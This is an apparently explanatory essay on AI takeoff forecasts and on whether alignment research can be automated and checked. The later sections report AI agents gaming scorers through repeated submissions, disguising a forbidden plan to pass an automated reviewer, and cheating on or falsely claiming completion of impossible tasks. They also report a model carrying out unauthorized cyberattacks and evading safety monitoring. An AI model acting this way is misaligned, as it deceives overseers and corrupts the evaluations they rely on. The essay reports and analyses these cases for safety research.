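Kokotajlo and Lifland expect more in *Takeoff Forecast*, which they wrote to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The forecast estimates how long each stage would take if people did all the research with a fixed supply of chips, then how much the AI of that stage would speed up that research.

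| Stage reached | Speed-up of software research | Time for humans alone to reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coder, but is faster and cheaper | 5 | 4 years |
| AI matches the best human AI researcher, but is faster and cheaper | 25 | 19 years |
| AI is vastly better than the best AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| AI is vastly better than the best human at every mental task | 2,000 | |

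At the median, the speed-ups compress more than a century of human research into about a year, but the uncertainty is huge. If the first stage arrived in March 2027, the 80% interval for the arrival of the last stage would run from June 2027 to after 2100.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such large speed-ups leave no room for any slow step. By the formula, a 2,000-fold speed-up is impossible if as little as 0.1% of the work gets no help from AI. The post imagines 200 research activities, each at least 0.1% of the total. If AI is little better than people at just ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow, and research as a whole can't go more than 100 times faster. The post also raises the problem of fuzzy tasks, such as answering subjective questions. A company that can't tell whether a model's answers are getting better can't improve them quickly, however fast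 the rest of its research goes.

One commenter replied that the definition of the second stage rules this out. An AI at that stage does the whole job at least as well as the best human researcher and 30 times faster. Even if it did the ten slow activities no better than people, it would finish them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic conceded misreading that stage but still found the highest speed-ups hard to accept.

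The reply is right about the definition, but if the second stage includes every judgment-heavy task in AI research, it may take much longer to reach. The same commenter also thought the objection overlooked the most important limit, computing power. Researchers who think 30 times faster have one thirtieth as much computation for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, from two informal polls and a guess, that this would reduce a 30-fold speed-up to about sevenfold.

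To get back to 25 or higher, the AI would have to learn more from each experiment. In their survey of eight current or former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answer was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one whose researchers were all average. Better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. The forecast of a fast takeoff therefore depends much more on the AI's research taste than on its coding.

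AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats automated coding as a first stage whose benefits shrink as the company runs short of computing power for experiments. In the fastest takeoffs it simulates, AI with better research taste helps build AI with even better taste, and each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. This "taste-only singularity" doesn't happen if new ideas become harder to find faster than taste improves. Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within one year and a 60% chance within three.

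These forecasts have changed a lot. The 2025 model pushed the expected date for full automation of coding back by three to five years, mainly because it assumed less help from AI along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

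The latest change came in November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the estimated doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. The update takes this to mean that AI is speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It now forecasts that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

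With a fixed mix of work, a 1.7-fold speed-up would mean that AI already helps with at least 41% of the research. That is more than today's chatbots contribute by writing scraps of code, but it is consistent with a speed-up that soon levels off. The figure can't show whether the speed-up will level off, because the formula gives nearly the same result for a small share of work done extremely fast as for a larger share done moderately fast.

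### Can AI choose experiments?

In the spring, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from using expensive resources as efficiently as top human researchers, which he equated with matching their taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a limited form of this skill. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, but the paper includes a similar example. In it, a researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and has to pick 500 million that will train a small model to predict good writing in all nine.

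To separate judgment from programming, the model being tested only describes experiments and interprets their results. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave them the same coder and the same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. The main measure is

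compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs ÷ chip hours the model needs

with both reaching the same score. If a model takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is two.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

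The growth rate increased substantially. From GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about 85-fold, or 6.4 doublings, in a little over three years. At the earlier rate, that would have taken seven and a half years. Opus 5.5 is therefore roughly four years ahead of the old trend, a lead that built up over several models.

The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration. Relative to the experts, it doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures can differ because progress on a task slows as the hours pass. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that does 10% better at every point will reach 99% of the expert's final score after 20 hours. The expert needs nearly 40 hours to get that far, so the model's multiplier is nearly two. For takeoff, the saving in chip hours is probably the more relevant figure, since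 computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. But it is weak evidence about whether AI can find results far beyond those of experts.

TasteVal also tests judgment under unusually good conditions, because every task has a reliable score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute. A model can make a poor choice, see the result and try something else. Jaffe and Sherburn tried removing this advantage on four tasks by hiding the scoring rule and the data for checking progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

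If a loss of about half is typical, working without the score sets a model back by one doubling, or three months at the current rate. The older and newer models lost similar proportions, so there is no sign here that taste improves more slowly without a checker. But there were only four tasks, and neither drop was statistically significant. The models also built their own substitute tests in almost every run, which would be harder in research with no clear goal.

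The models still had weaknesses. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for luck. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. This may matter less than it seems, because the human experts' submissions had none either, but it means TasteVal can't show how AI would do on research that needs a new idea.

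It also does not test the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points.

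TasteVal therefore weakens the claim that judgment in general will hold AI research back. Choosing experiments is a kind of judgment, and AI has quickly become good at it where results come back fast. The bottleneck may shift to picking problems and to experiments too large to repeat. Jaffe and Sherburn consider what would happen if AI improved just as fast at those parts. When they put their trend into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it applies results from one chip to data centres.

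Their second calculation uses an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. If AI does all the research, the TasteVal trend makes progress self-sustaining across most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and it doesn't sustain itself anywhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

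### A jump in one domain and a jump in everything

AI could quite possibly improve suddenly in one checkable domain, as it did in Go. Suppose it became 10,000 times faster than people at writing fast code for AI chips, instead of 100 times faster. If that kind of work filled 60% of research time, the extra speed would make research as a whole less than 2% faster. General ability would hardly change unless researchers could move much more of their work into that domain, as Greenblatt thinks they might in the extreme case.

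An abrupt jump in general ability would need a cause that affects many domains at once. Better pretraining and faster AI research are two candidates. Easy automatic checking helps speed up AI research, but by the formula, this effect stops growing once the checkable work is nearly instant. Any further acceleration has to come from speeding up judgment and expensive experiments.

Steady progress on that remaining work could still have a sudden effect. If AI does its share of the work 100 times faster, raising that share from 50% to 60% increases the overall speed-up from 2.0 to 2.5 times, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases the speed-up from nine to 50 times. The last few tasks therefore matter most, and they are likely to be the ones that are hard to check automatically. If research did run 50 times faster, a three-month gap between model releases would contain more than 12 years of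 progress at the old rate. Judged only by released models, that would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, even if every discovery along the way was small.

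## What happens to alignment work that no machine can score?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. If AI speeds up research mainly where machines can check the results, it may help alignment research less than capability research. In an invented example, checkable work makes up 90% of capability research but only half of alignment research. By the bottleneck formula, doing that work 100 times faster would make capability research about nine times faster but alignment research only about twice as fast. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) raise a similar concern in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*: the harder failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

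Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that poor checking slows capability research too, so companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their checking. But he warns that a company can retry a failed training run, whereas one that wrongly accepts an argument that a dangerous model is safe might not get a second chance. A commenter on the essay added that progress in capability can eventually be measured in hard figures such as revenue and chip production, while people can judge alignment only by fallible means.

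### Why alignment has no final score

Finishing a game of Go shows who won, but researchers can't test whether a powerful model is safe by giving it a real chance to do serious harm. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains that researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the behaviour that matters.

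Even the substitutes require a narrow definition of the goal. Chen and colleagues count a model as deceptive if, when a user presses it, it states something it privately knows to be false. This definition doesn't cover a model that misleads people by leaving things out.

Some failures are also too rare to see in testing. If a model behaves dangerously once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss the problem 99% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure. At that rate, a model that has a hundred million conversations a day would still fail about a hundred times a day.

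A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system, working as a researcher, that saves a test for scheming (covertly pursuing an objective) in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the tested model can see. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a human reviewer might not look for it. After incidents in cybersecurity testing, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules.

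Combining the evidence is another hard judgment, because the overall assessment can be badly wrong even if every study is sound on its own terms. Suppose ten studies each find a result that is twice as likely if the next model is not scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, they lower the chance of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or 50 times as high.

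Science often corrects such errors eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on this process, because a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the mistake.

### Is checking easier than producing?

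The missing score matters less if people can judge alignment research more easily than they can do it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people are too quick to assume that checking is easier. The intuition often comes from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so checking is easy there by definition. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

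Paul Christiano replied that everyday experience supports the intuition that checking work is easier than doing it. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He argued that hard cases matter less than they seem because the person checking can refuse them. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is barely over, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, you can send back a program if you can't tell whether it stops.

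Wentworth answered that sending work back helps less when someone may be looking for cases that fool the checker. He said reviewers manage because they don't have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error meant death. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a problem. He added that a security hole in a large program may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so people could have AIs search for flaws and check only the ones the AIs report.

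Another commenter saw a gap in this plan. A safety assessment has to show that no serious flaws remain, but people can keep confirming and fixing reported flaws without ever learning whether any are left.

The two also disagreed about the evidence. Wentworth thought that having no known examples of flaws that people can't recognize proves little, since people would mostly fail to notice such flaws. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. He had looked at results from a contest to write innocent-looking programs that secretly do something harmful, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

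Much of the dispute depends on what evidence the producer supplies with the work. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes to make a number with exactly two prime factors. Confirming that it has exactly two is very hard from the number alone, but trivial for someone who also has the primes. People could make alignment research easier to check by accepting only work that comes with evidence they can follow. But nobody knows whether such evidence exists for the claim that a highly capable model is safe.

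The alignment researcher Jan Leike has argued that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which Leike co-authored, offers some first-hand evidence for this. The team spent far less time understanding and verifying AI agents' ideas than it would have needed to come up with them. But those ideas addressed a problem with a numerical score, and the team expects hard-to-verify ideas to appear if developers reward only results.

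Carlsmith adds that anyone who believes people could solve alignment on their own must also believe they could recognize a solution. But people usually have good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to get the work right, and they may not have good reason to think the same of an AI. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, which suggests that such research is hard to judge even when people do it.

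### Three kinds of alignment research

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | What people check it against | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A numerical score | Lowering a model's rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |
| "Normal science" | Experiments and mathematics | Testing an explanation of what happens inside a model |
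| Conceptual research | Argument | Describing how AI could become dangerous, or making the overall case that a model is safe |

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, mostly belongs in the second row. Carlsmith cites a study in which researchers traced how a model worked backward to a false answer in its written reasoning. They then altered the internal features involved to test whether those features produced the behaviour. No single number measures how good the explanation is, but experiments can show that its predictions are wrong.

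Conceptual research can take the same skills as science, but its claims can't be tested. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Conceptual work can also become testable. Researchers once discussed deceptive models only in theory, and can now test some of those ideas on real models.

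Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds. Alignment researchers can run experiments at computer speed, inspect the insides of the models they study and often use less computing power than capability researchers. He is more worried about the third kind, because people have a weak record of settling questions in fields like philosophy and futurism. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that developers could build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, though he expects that safe superintelligence would need much more conceptual work.

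Bowkis and colleagues think judgment is needed earlier than this division suggests. Even routine-looking tests for bad behaviour in a model require someone to decide which behaviours to look for, what setting to create and how to read an ambiguous result. Small errors in those choices can distort the overall assessment.

Greenblatt's experience supports both views. In Redwood Research's post, he describes getting AI agents to complete parts of fairly straightforward safety projects that would take a person a day to a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was poor judgment, as the agents made bad choices or judged something good when it wasn't. He often made up for this by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which added low-value work. He expects that AI will soon be able to do many weeks of safety research if people specify it well, and presumes the same of capability research that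 doesn't need heavy computing.

### Giving AI agents a score to improve

Wen and colleagues tested how far agents could get on an alignment problem with a score. In their problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model has to teach a stronger one, as people may someday have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model has to learn more than its teacher knows. The score is

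performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. With a teacher that is right 60% of the time and a ceiling of 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two researchers had already spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000.

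The 0.97 probably overstates the advance, because the agents could submit results to the scorer as often as they liked and keep the best. Their methods did less well on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, the latter about twice the human result. The second best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made programming worse. When the team adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic also acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

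Chen and colleagues ran a broader experiment in August 2026. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy and leaks of private information. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The share of the gap closed on one benchmark was

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

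The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which favours methods that work on every benchmark. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, while an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

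The agents also did better than people, though the comparison favored the agents. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together covered seven of the ten problems. The agents passed the best human idea on each problem after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, compared with 85% for the agents' best methods across several runs. But the agents' best method beat the best human idea by only 20%.

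Starting agents from a human idea made no difference to their scores. As in TasteVal, the agents seemed able to choose their own direction when results came back quickly.

A final test came closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, its best data set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. But the agent had optimized for the same kind of audit that produced these scores. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures and did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

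These experiments show that AI can already do useful alignment research where people have built a good score, but building one remains difficult. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents without a score to improve. They propose training a model to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of models, and developing ways to automatically turn a few examples of a new failure into a test.

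### How agents cheat, and why more searching makes it worse

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the agents couldn't see the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions and receive a score. They worked out that if they changed one prediction and the score rose, the new answer was right. They used this method to find the answers to the five questions they were least sure about. This raised their score without improving their method for training a model.

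The team had not predicted this or the other ways agents cheated. When it capped the number of submissions, the cheating stopped only under very strict limits, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

Some agents also cheated when they were asked to predict whether pieces of code were correct. They ran the code against tests and read off the answers. Running tests is good practice in an ordinary programming job, but here it defeated the purpose of the experiment, which used programming to stand in for work that is harder to check. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

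More searching makes such problems worse, for the same reason that repeated attempts can find a rare right answer. Suppose one method in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets a perfect score, which no honest method can do. The top-scoring method will then be an exploit about 1% of the time if agents try ten methods, and more than 99% of the time if they try 5,000.

Random errors cause a milder form of the problem. If 150 equally good methods each get a score with a typical error of three points, the highest score will be about eight points too high. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and 26 of those involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In other cases, agents imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer.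 No cheating attempt became a reported result, although the 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught.

Using several benchmarks and hiding another seems to have helped. When agents improved their score on only one benchmark, the results did not generalize. But these defences need benchmarks that measure the right thing in several ways, and the hardest parts of alignment lack such benchmarks.

A human judge can have the same weakness as an automatic scorer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI to win reviewers' approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers overlook. Suppose a body of research contains 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 95%, and ten subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They find 97 errors and miss 13. If training then removes all the obvious errors, they find two and miss eight. The research has improved, but by far less than the drop in detected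 errors suggests. If the AI also produces twice as much research at the same error rate, reviewers miss 16 errors, more than the original 13.

Current models often cheat when they can't succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible task 29% of the time. A faulty checker that rewards such cheating can create an alignment problem as well as bad programs. In one experiment, researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 practice environments that they knew it could exploit. In later simulations, it carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring to complete its tasks, though the researchers found no sign that it sought to preserve itself or sabotage research.

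### Debate and other help for human judges

One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. It builds on Christiano's observation that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. A judge who couldn't find the weak step in a long argument might recognize it once the opposing AI points it out.

Researchers can test debate on questions with known answers. Carlsmith suggests having one AI defend the true answer and another a false one, then measuring how often a judge who doesn't know the subject chooses correctly. A harder test would use recent results in string theory that the AIs have not seen, with physicists from other fields as judges. Researchers could also insert mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether debate helps people find them.

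Success on such tests would not guarantee success on the hardest questions. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however many debates they heard. Human experts judging superhuman research might be in a similar position. But he thinks work at the level of the best human researchers, which is the level his plan requires, is much easier to judge.

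Jury trials are a rough precedent, since lawyers on each side point out weaknesses in the other's case. Wentworth takes juries' unreliability as a sign that ordinary people often can't recognize a flaw even after someone explains it. A commenter replied that juries may be unreliable for other reasons, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

Bowkis and colleagues raise two more specific difficulties. Debate breaks a large question into smaller ones, but some of those will still need judgment, such as how far results from a small model apply to a large one. A safety assessment also has to combine many uncertain findings that may share the same mistakes. The usual form of debate has no good way to do this because it fits the parts together like steps in a logical argument. Bowkis and colleagues still think breaking up the question is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

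Another approach is to study how an AI behaves as tasks get harder. Researchers could train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones they can still mark, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't mark. Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help train AIs to judge less clearly defined research. Bowkis and colleagues object that if nobody can evaluate the results of a task, nobody can directly confirm that the training has carried over to it.

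People can judge the source of the work as well as the work itself. Carlsmith compares this with an employer whose code review catches innocent mistakes but not bugs that an employee hides on purpose. The review is enough if the employer has good reason to trust the employee. Tools that revealed whether an AI was trying to deceive people could give alignment researchers similar reason to trust its work, but they would then need a way to check the tools.

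### What a formal proof can settle

Formal proof eliminates the need for a human judge in one part of the problem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, which made them impractical for most software.

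The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, but a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of them, because the number of possible files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where a test program calls one of the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Within those limits, they rule out crashes and memory errors. They don't show that a library returns correct results, so an image library could pass while returning the wrong picture every time.

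Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point more generally in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for Runtime Verification, which specializes in formal methods, and they welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 translated a piece of software into formal language and proposed 16 fixes from a couple of short prompts. But a proof applies only to the model of the software and the properties that someone wrote down. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing the properties and assumptions.

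Some of the most important properties have never been written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses bugs that break unstated rules about how a program should behave. For example, an online shop may apply the same discount twice without causing any error that an automatic tool would notice. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. Models can therefore help people find unstated rules, but someone still has to decide whether a surprising behaviour is wrong.

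For alignment, proofs may be most useful for checking the software around a model. Chen and colleagues relied on the operating system to keep hidden tests away from their agents, and a proof could show that such a barrier has no gaps of a specified kind. Proving that the model itself is honest would require a formal definition of honesty that covers lies, misleading omissions and cases nobody has thought of. Carlsmith classes formalizing such ideas as conceptual research, so people would have to decide through argument what the proof checker should check.
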